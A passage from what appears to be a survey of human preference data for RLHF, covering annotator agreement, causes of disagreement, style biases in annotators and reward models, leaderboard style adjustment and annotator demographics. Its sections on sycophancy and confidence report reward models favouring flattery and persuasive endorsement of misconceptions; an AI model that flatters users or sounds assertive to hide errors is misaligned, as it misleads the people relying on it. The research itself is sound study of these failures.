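| Lv and colleagues | 2026 | Long research reports | Experts | 71.4% |

These figures aren't directly comparable because the number of options differed. The 60% agreement from 2019 was on a choice among four options, where random choice gives only 25%. That works out to a kappa of 0.47, which with two options would correspond to about 73% agreement. By that measure, the researchers in 2019 agreed with each other about as well as the workers did in 2020.

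The difficulty of the pairs affects agreement at least as much. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Agreement was about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, but those judgments were no longer independent. Lv and colleagues deliberately made their task hard by removing reports with evident errors and keeping the two best for each question. Their 71.4% agreement might therefore reflect more careful judgment than a higher figure on easier pairs.

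Projects also differ in how they choose and train annotators. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the screening for InstructGPT favoured people whose labels matched the researchers'. The separate group agreed more often even though it skipped this screening. Lv and colleagues admitted experts only after they matched at least 80% of the researchers' answers on practice pairs. Agreement after such training partly shows that people have learned one team's standard.

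Agreement figures also depend on how a study handles close calls. When the summarization researchers compared workers' choices with their own, they left out pairs where either person had no preference, which tends to raise agreement. Lv and colleagues made experts choose every time. The figures also depend on the unit being counted. Lu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 87.7% of judgments about whether a single reply was acceptable, but they picked exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62.0% of situations.

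### From agreement to accuracy

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the extent that it measures what its designers intend. Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability, but it supports conclusions about validity only with further assumptions about how annotators make mistakes.

Suppose one answer in each pair really is more helpful. Each annotator picks it with probability $q$, and one annotator's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

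$$P(\text{agree}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2P(\text{agree}) - 1}}{2}$$

For 73% agreement, the square root of 0.46 is about 0.68, so $q$ is 0.84, meaning each annotator is right about 84% of the time. Accuracy is higher than agreement because one of the two annotators is still right whenever they disagree.

The equation has another solution, 0.16. Annotators who picked the less helpful answer 84% of the time would agree with each other just as often.

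Even if annotators are right more often than wrong, the 84% figure holds only if every pair is equally hard. Suppose they are always right on 46% of pairs and guess on the other 54%. They agree on all the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, so the agreement rate is again 73%, but each annotator is right only 73% of the time.

In the summarization project, most of the disagreement among workers probably wasn't guesswork. Taking the majority choice of three workers raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If all the disagreement came from guessing, the majority would have matched the researchers no more often than a single worker did. The result is close to the roughly 78% that the formula predicts if every pair is equally hard and the researchers are as accurate as the workers.

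Independence is the more dangerous assumption. For example, two annotators might ignore helpfulness and each pick the longer answer 84% of the time, even if the longer answer is more helpful in half of all pairs.

| | Annotators who look for helpfulness | Annotators who look for length |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 73% | 73% |
| Each picks the more helpful answer | 84% | 50% |
| Both pick the more helpful answer | 71% | 37% |
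| Both pick the less helpful answer | 3% | 37% |
| A majority of three picks the more helpful answer | 93% | 50% |

The agreement rate is identical, but the annotators who prefer longer answers do no better than chance at picking the helpful one. Similarly, two annotators who both admire the formal letter to the landlord agree completely, even though the letter doesn't get the tenant her deposit back.

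High agreement between AI annotators has the same limitation. Jin and colleagues had six language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, judge the same pairs as their doctoral students. The models agreed with each other 90–96% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, 93% agreement would imply that each model was right about 96% of the time. But models that learned from similar text may well share mistakes. Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' choices reliably reflect human preferences. Their better evidence is that the models agreed with the students 74–90% of the time, though that still compares one set of judgments with another.

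*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns that if the same workers supply the training data and judge the finished model, a good result shows that the model has learned to satisfy them, but not that their judgments capture what the developer cares about. Testing validity requires evidence other than another opinion, such as whether the code ran or the user got their deposit back.

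### How disagreement limits a reward model's score

Developers test a reward model by checking how often it gives the higher score to the answer an annotator chose. If annotators choose the more helpful answer 84% of the time, a reward model that always did so would score only 84%. If annotators instead choose the longer answer 84% of the time, and length is unrelated to helpfulness, that same model would score 50%, while a program that counted words would score 84%.

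Lv and colleagues call their experts' 71.4% agreement a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the experts' preferences. Their system predicted the preferred report 65.7% of the time, and they attribute most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs.

A reward model can, however, predict annotators' preferences more often than annotators agree with each other. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed on helpfulness 69% of the time, while the team's reward models predicted the preferred reply 74–78% of the time. The two figures may come from different pairs of replies, but a gap in this direction is unsurprising, because a model can learn the typical choice and individual annotators sometimes depart from it. If 80% of annotators prefer answer A, a model that always predicts A will be right 80% of the time, but two annotators drawn at random will agree only 68% of the time.

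Lv and colleagues tested their system against the majority choice of three experts, which could make the ceiling even higher. If every pair is equally hard, 71.4% agreement implies that a system that always picked the better report would match the majority about 92% of the time. The ceiling is 71.4% only if the experts were guessing on every pair where they didn't all share a firm view. It probably lies between these two figures, so the system may have much more room to improve than Lv and colleagues suggest.

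### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual judgments from two datasets that had previously been published with only combined judgments. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 contains scores for about 12,000 pairs.

The researchers counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different replies and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. Annotators strongly preferred different replies on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

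The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and recorded the likely causes. The main ones appear below, and a pair could have more than one.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one reply describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | A question about gold and silver necklaces gets 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
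| Format | Two comparisons of regional hot pots, one as a numbered list and one under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for a beginner | 10% | 10% |
| Answering or refusing | A request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Two replies that object to a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
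| Errors | A reply that recommends the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their evidence suggests this but can't fully separate the two. They inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, and because most pairs of replies differ in length, they could nearly always cite length as an explanation. No annotator repeated a judgment, so some of the apparent differences in taste may be inconsistency in how each person judges the same reply.

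Annotators as a group tend to favour longer replies, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often differ over how much detail they want. These findings are compatible because annotators can prefer longer replies on average and still disagree often about particular replies. Differences in background can also lead annotators to disagree, particularly over what is offensive or unsafe.

#### What better instructions can remove

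Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether clearer instructions would reduce these disagreements. Other projects suggest that the answer depends on the cause.

Instructions help most when annotators weigh two goals differently. When Dai and colleagues asked for one overall preference, each crowdworker had to decide how much safety mattered compared with helpfulness, and agreement was 61.7%. Asking about the two separately raised agreement to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. The researchers also approved at least 90% of the separate labels they inspected, compared with under 80% of the overall ones. The developer still has to make the trade-off, but does so once instead of leaving it to each worker. A written policy on when to refuse would probably reduce disagreement over refusals in the same way.

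Annotators' errors are harder to fix with written instructions alone, because an annotator needs time, sources and sometimes expertise to catch a mistake. Anthropic's workers, for example, often chose responses with dead links.

When a request is unclear, annotators can't learn from general instructions which meaning the user intended. A developer can give them more of the user's context or tell them to favour replies that ask what the user meant. On questions of style, a rule such as "prefer the shorter reply" would increase agreement by replacing annotators' different tastes with the developer's. The labels would be more reliable but no more valid, and possibly less so, since a user who wanted the detail would be worse off.

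In Lv and colleagues' project, experts disagreed in 29% of comparisons between two experts' choices, despite careful preparation. The guidelines defined four criteria, ranked them for use when they conflicted, and warned against rewarding length or formatting for its own sake. Experts were also encouraged to spend 10–15 minutes on each pair. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. That difference would fit with instructions doing less to settle matters of taste, although the responses in some topics may have been more closely matched.

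### What developers lose by dropping contested pairs

A developer can raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment by deleting the pairs that annotators disagree on. Suppose annotators agree 85% of the time on 60 pairs and 55% of the time on another 40, for an average of 73%. Deleting the 40 hard pairs raises the figure to 85%. A reward model tested only on the remaining pairs will usually score higher too. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to go back to the full set of judgments.

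Deleting the pairs that annotators disagree on removes noise, but it also removes evidence that people want different things. The reward model then has little chance to learn which requests call for caution in assuming what the user wants.

Keeping contested pairs in the training data doesn't by itself produce a reward model that can identify them. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the gap between its scores for the two replies in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 where they strongly preferred opposite replies. Training on each annotator's label separately didn't solve the problem. When the researchers used small gaps to identify contested pairs, standard reward models did slightly worse than guessing.

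Reward models that predict a spread of opinion for each reply, as well as an average, gave better results. Given one contested pair and one pair on which annotators agreed, these models identified the contested one 58–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The version that predicted an average and a spread was as good as standard models at predicting which reply annotators preferred. The improvement is modest, and a developer who relied on it would still miss many contested pairs.

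AI judges, which developers often use to evaluate finished models, can also pick a winner too readily. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of pairs with high agreement. The researchers also used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. Eight of these were unclear, and for six of those, at least one model had responded with a clarifying question. That response lost in five of the six cases.

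Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks so that models don't lose points for a defensible choice. That makes sense for ranking overall ability. Removing them from training data could be harmful, because the tenant's one-line request is unclear in much the same way, and the reply that would have served her best began by asking questions.

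## Features of an answer that win comparisons without helping

An annotator can see at a glance that the formal letter to the landlord is long, neatly laid out and confidently worded. Checking that the statute it cites exists would take several minutes, and learning whether the letter works would take weeks. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argue in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that annotators tend to judge by surface properties such as fluency because these take less effort to assess than factual accuracy.

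Cues such as length are often informative. Suppose an annotator can tell which reply is more helpful in 40% of pairs. If she guesses on the rest, she picks the more helpful reply 70% of the time. If the longer reply is more helpful in 60% of pairs and she uses length to decide the rest, she picks the more helpful reply 76% of the time. Her labels are more accurate, but she now picks the longer reply in 84% of pairs, when it is more helpful in only 60%.

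If an annotator tends to prefer longer replies, a reward model trained on her choices can predict most of them from the word count. The language model then learns to write longer replies, which is easier than writing more useful ones. Once it pads every reply, length no longer signals helpfulness, but the reward model still gives longer replies higher scores.

### Length

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred replies were consistently but only modestly longer than rejected ones, and that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence. People also don't prefer longer replies indefinitely. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, annotators tended to favour the longer reply when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until repetition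 became a problem.

These patterns don't show whether people like length itself or the content that comes with it. To separate the two, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite replies with more length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, exaggerating one feature at a time. In one example, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise became a sprawling one about "cardiovascular system functionality". The model then rewrote each exaggerated reply to remove the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten by the model. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and reward models and AI judges compared replies made the same way.

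Across the five features, people slightly preferred the plainer version. The average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The models chose the wordier reply about 60% of the time. In ordinary preference data, longer replies often contain more information, so a reward model has trouble learning whether people liked the length or the information. Training can then enlarge the error. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Eisenstein and colleagues found that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the original data.

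Some state-of-the-art reward models wrongly penalize wordy answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found this in tests on school mathematics, where an answer can be shortened or padded and remain correct. DeBERTa, an older model, scored the wordy answers higher.

### Formatting and warmth

People seem to like lists for their own sake. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from a widely used reward-model training set, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one reply had list formatting, that reply won 65.5% of the time. In the rewriting experiment, people still favoured lists about as often as the reward models did. Formatting differs from padding in this respect, although the experiment didn't test whether readers understood or used the lists better.

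*From Lists to Emojis* documents similar preferences for links, bold text and emojis. It also shows that a reward model can develop a significant formatting bias when biased examples make up less than 1% of its training data.

Voters also favor warm replies. On the Arena leaderboard, formerly Chatbot Arena, a language model classified the tone of replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke.

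Arena didn't vary the tone while keeping the content the same, so the 64% may partly reflect better answers. A model that can do what the user asked may also sound more cheerful than one that can't.

### Confidence and complexity

Hosking and colleagues ran two experiments in 2023 on what annotators' scores leave out. In the first, crowdworkers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. Four language models had written most of the texts, and people had written the rest. A separate group of crowdworkers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score:

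$$\text{score} \approx b - \sum_k w_k e_k$$

Here $e_k$ records whether annotators marked error $k$, and $w_k$ is the number of points lost for that error. Lasso regression, which fits these weights, sets $w_k$ to zero when error $k$ adds little to the prediction.

Refusing a reasonable request lowered overall scores the most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the request) lowered them far less, so the scores under-represented both. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, received no weight, but they were also the rarest, so this doesn't show that annotators are indifferent to them.

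This analysis covers only errors that crowdworkers noticed. For the second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write in different styles. They instructed models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and unsure, to use technical language, or to use words suited to a child. A baseline set had no style instruction. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the 1,500 texts for quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity.

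The researchers also checked 300 texts carefully themselves. The table shows the percentage of texts with each error, leaving out refusals.

| Style requested | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
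| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in assertive texts as in cautious ones, while crowdworkers found them less than a third as often in assertive texts as in cautious ones. Crowdworkers found errors at over half the researchers' rate in cautious texts, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive texts.

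The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only about 60 texts per style and knew what they were testing. Cautious texts also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which explains some of the difference between styles. But it doesn't explain why crowdworkers reported fewer errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones.

Technical language didn't have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at similar rates in simple and complex texts, and the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones. But complexity may have hidden repetition from crowdworkers, who found it in only 3.2% of complex texts, while the researchers found it in 15.2%. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that differed in jargon. Apparent expertise may therefore mislead reward models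 more than people.

The effect of confidence on overall quality scores is harder to isolate. Hosking and colleagues report that quality correlates with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. But they asked crowdworkers how "assertive and persuasive" each text was, and people may find a good answer persuasive because it is good.

The hidden instructions also changed the content. When one model was told to sound unsure, it answered a question about making sloe gin by saying it didn't know much about sloe gin and explaining how to make ordinary gin. Anyone who wanted sloe gin would reasonably give that answer a low score. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that confidence hides errors than that people reward confidence for its own sake.

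The researchers also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers had similar quality scores. They call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether preference data rewards sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. They took 15,000 pairs from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the two replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature mattered:

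$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

The value $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ shows how strongly the feature predicts people's choices. If two replies differ only in a feature with a weight of 0.24, the reply with more of it wins 56% of the time, which is about as large as any single effect the team found.

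Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply annotators preferred, although authoritativeness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs the team set aside for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

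However, the measure of agreement covers the user's preferences as well as her beliefs, so it also counts replies that aren't sycophantic. A reply to the tenant counts if it uses the polite tone she asked for, as does a sycophantic reply that confirms her mistaken view of tenancy law.

At Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues drew this distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate how far each reply agreed with it, from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. On a test set of 299 examples, the model's judgment of whether agreement was inappropriate matched that of the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

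The researchers applied this method to Bai and colleagues' data, Arena votes and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. For each dataset, the table shows how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Type of claim | Bai and colleagues' data | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
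| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, agreeableness has a small effect on which reply wins. Most often, the two replies were equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in Bai and colleagues' data and on Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people mostly favour agreement where it is appropriate, which weakens the claim that human feedback simply teaches models to flatter.

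Arena's 23.4-point gap, the largest in the table, is an exception. It concerns moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged to be wrong. Arena's voters choose the reply they like, whereas Community Alignment's annotators took part in a study of diverse values. This difference may explain part of the contrast, but the datasets also contain different conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions. They asked crowdworkers to choose between a reply that explained the mistake and a persuasive one that endorsed it. The workers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was more believable.

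A reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive endorsement of a misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the endorsement, but chose the endorsement in 45% of the hardest cases. The crowdworkers weren't the people who held the misconceptions, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement. Their mistakes show that false arguments can convince people, but don't measure how much people enjoy being told they are right.

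### Adjusting a win rate for style

Leaderboards can adjust for style after collecting votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which the leaderboard first presented in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They add terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model. With length alone, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{\text{length of A's reply} - \text{length of B's reply}}{\text{length of A's reply} + \text{length of B's reply}}$$

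Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths after adjustment, and $\gamma$ measures how much length affects votes. Dividing by the total length makes a 20-word difference count more between replies of 20 and 40 words than between replies of 500 and 520.

Suppose models A and B are compared 1,000 times. In 800 comparisons, A writes 600 words and B writes 200, and A wins 504 (63%). In the other 200, their replies are equally long, and A wins 96 (48%). A's overall win rate is therefore 60%.

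When the lengths are equal, $z$ is 0, so the 48% win rate gives a difference in strength of −0.08. When A writes three times as much, $z$ is 0.5, and matching the 63% win rate requires a $\gamma$ of about 1.22. The adjusted win rate is the 48% that the formula predicts at equal length, and A drops from first place to second.

Arena's real adjustment also includes headings, bold text and lists, and it estimates the effect of each across many models. Length had the largest effect. In the 2024 results, the adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B considerably. A later version also adjusted for tone and emojis, which lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and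 how long replies take to load.

### When longer really is better

The adjustment discounts useful detail as well as padding. Suppose that in 300 of the 800 comparisons where A wrote more, the extra words contained something the user needed, and A won 270 of them. In the other 500, the extra words were padding, and A won 234, or 47%. The totals are the same as before, but voters rewarded only the useful content. Model A was more helpful, but the adjustment still lowered its rank. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give the example of an answer that explains its reasoning, which may be both longer and better.

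The same problem arises when developers change a reward model. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the effect of length, but concedes that people may rightly favour thorough explanations and sometimes ask for them. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites results from Bu and colleagues in which two methods of reducing length bias both lowered the reward model's accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer reply. Correcting for one feature can also shift training pressure onto others, so a model no longer rewarded for length may learn to flatter instead.

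Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a more targeted remedy, adding training pairs in which a reply with an exaggerated feature loses to the reply people originally preferred. On average, the reward model's disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, probably because the original model hadn't favoured either more than people did.

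Style can also be worth having for its own sake. In the Manning edition of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert argues that style is hard to separate from information and that people value it. If training makes a model more fun to talk to, users gain something. By that standard, people who vote for a warm reply haven't made a mistake, and an adjusted leaderboard no longer shows which model they would rather use.

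Whether a preference is a bias depends on why people have it. The facts can prove an annotator wrong if she chooses a confident reply because it seems more accurate, but not if she chooses a list because she likes lists. To tell these apart, a researcher could ask people to compare two replies, show them a careful fact-check of both, and ask again. If many switched away from the confident reply, they had probably used confidence as a sign of accuracy. If they still preferred the list, that would look more like taste.

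Rewriting experiments help by changing style while keeping content as similar as possible. They should also include replies whose extra detail is useful, to test whether people and reward models favor useful detail but not padding. *One Bias After Another* sensibly allows a reward model to respond to length, as long as length alone doesn't make it prefer a wrong answer. People can still sincerely like a format that makes instructions harder to follow, so the strongest test is whether the format affects what they manage to do.

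For some features, the right amount depends on the situation. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures the praise in a reply and subtracts the amount that the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. Enthusiastic praise for simple arithmetic suits a five-year-old but is excessive for an engineer.

Deciding which replies contain excessive praise still takes judgment. When two experienced schoolteachers did this, their kappa was 0.58 with each other and averaged 0.45 with the researchers. An annotation project could use the same approach for length by asking annotators how much detail a request needs before showing them the replies.

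### Changing how annotators work

The 2023 results suggest that letting annotators look things up, the simplest remedy, does little by itself. Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers who marked errors to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, yet they still reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The workers earned £0.60 per pair of texts, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, they had to check both texts for seven kinds of error and score their overall quality.

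More time would probably help annotators, especially if projects paid for checking rather than for finished items. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers shows that careful people can find many of the errors crowdworkers miss. But the researchers probably had more time, and they also had more expertise and more reason to care, so the comparison can't show which of these a developer should pay for. A project could find out by varying time, pay and access to tools separately and by including replies with known mistakes.

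Presentation can sway even experts, who are a natural choice for specialized prompts because an ordinary annotator might not understand the sources. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) gave crowdworkers, experts and language models answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical errors. An expert who doesn't check a claim may also miss an error in it, particularly outside her own field.

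Asking annotators to judge accuracy, clarity and tone separately can stop a good quality from hiding a bad one, and it lets the developer decide how much each should count. Dai and colleagues found higher agreement when annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, which suggests that the approach worked for those two qualities.

In *Style Over Substance*, rating qualities separately significantly improved language models' judgments, especially on factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments. Asking annotators about accuracy separately doesn't give them the knowledge to judge it.

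Annotators also let their overall impression influence their answers to specific questions. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in it, although neither depends on the prompt. The same effect could lead annotators to report too few errors in a polished answer.

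Asking workers to check for specific errors first made their overall scores track nearly every kind of error more closely than the scores of workers who gave only an overall rating. That should help with errors people can spot, such as a reply that ignores part of the request. For errors annotators would miss, someone else could check the facts first and show them the results, so that they can focus on judgments that depend on preference.

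Replacing annotators with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time.

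## Who the annotators are and whose preferences the average reflects

A developer can train annotators well, pay them to check facts, and still learn only what those people like. The reward model then applies their preferences to everyone who uses the system.

### The people behind the datasets

About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, roughly three-quarters were under 35, and about nine in ten had a degree. Their most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors didn't represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them.

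Bai and colleagues relied mainly on U.S. workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and added freelancers from Upwork. About two-thirds of the core workers they surveyed were white. Their pool was therefore quite different from the other team's, and neither team recruited people to match a population of users.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought a broader range of annotators. They recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They matched samples of 300 people each in the UK and the US to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Because most Prolific workers outside those two countries live elsewhere in Europe and North America, they ran 33 separate country studies to spread recruitment across the rest of the world. The sample still skews white, Western and educated.

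Each participant described how an AI system should behave and then held six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models replied to the opening message, and participants scored each reply with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues gave participants no definition of a good reply, and they told the models to write no more than 50 words so that length would matter less.

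Many of these people weren't regular users of chatbots. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of them in 2025. In 2023, only 5% of this group had used language models daily and 19% had never used one. Two years later, 32% used them daily and 2% had never used one. Their stated preferences changed much less, and 92% agreed that their own description from 2023 still reflected what they wanted.

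### Whether groups prefer different models

PRISM participants from different backgrounds mostly asked about similar things. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether traits such as age, gender and region predicted who raised them. About 11% of the links they tested were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For instance, older people asked more about travel and elections. But 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw of participants.

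Model rankings differed more visibly. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. These are among the largest shifts in the data, and some of the regional groups were small. Random samples of 100 people varied so much that the top ten models were hard to separate, so a group of that size can rank the models differently by chance, even if its tastes are typical.

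A much larger study called HUMAINE, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), reduces this problem. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US. Each participant sent the same messages to two of 28 models, at least three times, then picked an overall winner or declared a tie. The researchers work at Prolific, which supplied the participants, so their employer has a commercial interest in the finding that recruitment matters.

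Petrova and colleagues filled 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, with roughly 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons in each. They then extended the Bradley–Terry model so that each model has an overall strength $\theta$ and a small adjustment $u$ for each group that a participant belongs to:

$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left[(u_A^{\text{age}} + u_A^{\text{eth}} + u_A^{\text{pol}}) - (u_B^{\text{age}} + u_B^{\text{eth}} + u_B^{\text{pol}})\right]$$

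$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + \nu + e^{-\eta}}$$

The term $\nu$ allows for ties. Fitting all the adjustments together helps separate the effect of being young from that of, say, voting Democrat, since many participants are young and vote Democrat.

The last step, called post-stratification, uses census data to correct for the sample's mix of ages without recruiting anyone new. Suppose a model's age adjustment is +0.6 among the young, 0 in the middle group and −0.6 among the old. In a sample with equal numbers in each group, these average to zero. If the groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of adults in the census, the average is −0.06, which slightly lowers the model's score.

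Model rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

On a list of 28 models, 1.3 or 1.5 places is a small change. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a slight difference in taste could move one several places. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall with a probability of 95.6%, also came first among older people in both countries. It would help to know how far ranks shift between randomly formed groups of the same size.

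### How much a person's background explains

Rankings can exaggerate differences between groups because they don't show how well someone's age or ethnicity predicts that person's choices. Ratings of AI-generated images measure this more directly. For the DIVE dataset, described in *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The participants scored 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that produced it, for how harmful they found them and how harmful they thought others would find them.

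The table shows the chance that a person from the first group gives a higher score than a person from the second. The chance would be 50% if the groups did not differ.

| Groups compared | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Black and white raters | 57% | 53% |
| Generation Z and Generation X | 50.3% | 50.2% |

All these differences are statistically significant but small, and the last is close to zero. If scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, a figure of 57% would mean the two averages were about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Whether a rater was Black or white would then account for less than 2% of the variation in scores. Overall agreement between raters was low, with a reliability of 0.24, so most of the disagreement must come from something other than these traits.

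Small average differences between groups can still matter for particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that one group would usually flag as unsafe and everyone else would usually pass. Among the 450 images chosen for possible bias or stereotyping, they found 24–28 such images each for Black, Latino and South Asian raters. A pool without these raters would probably miss those images.

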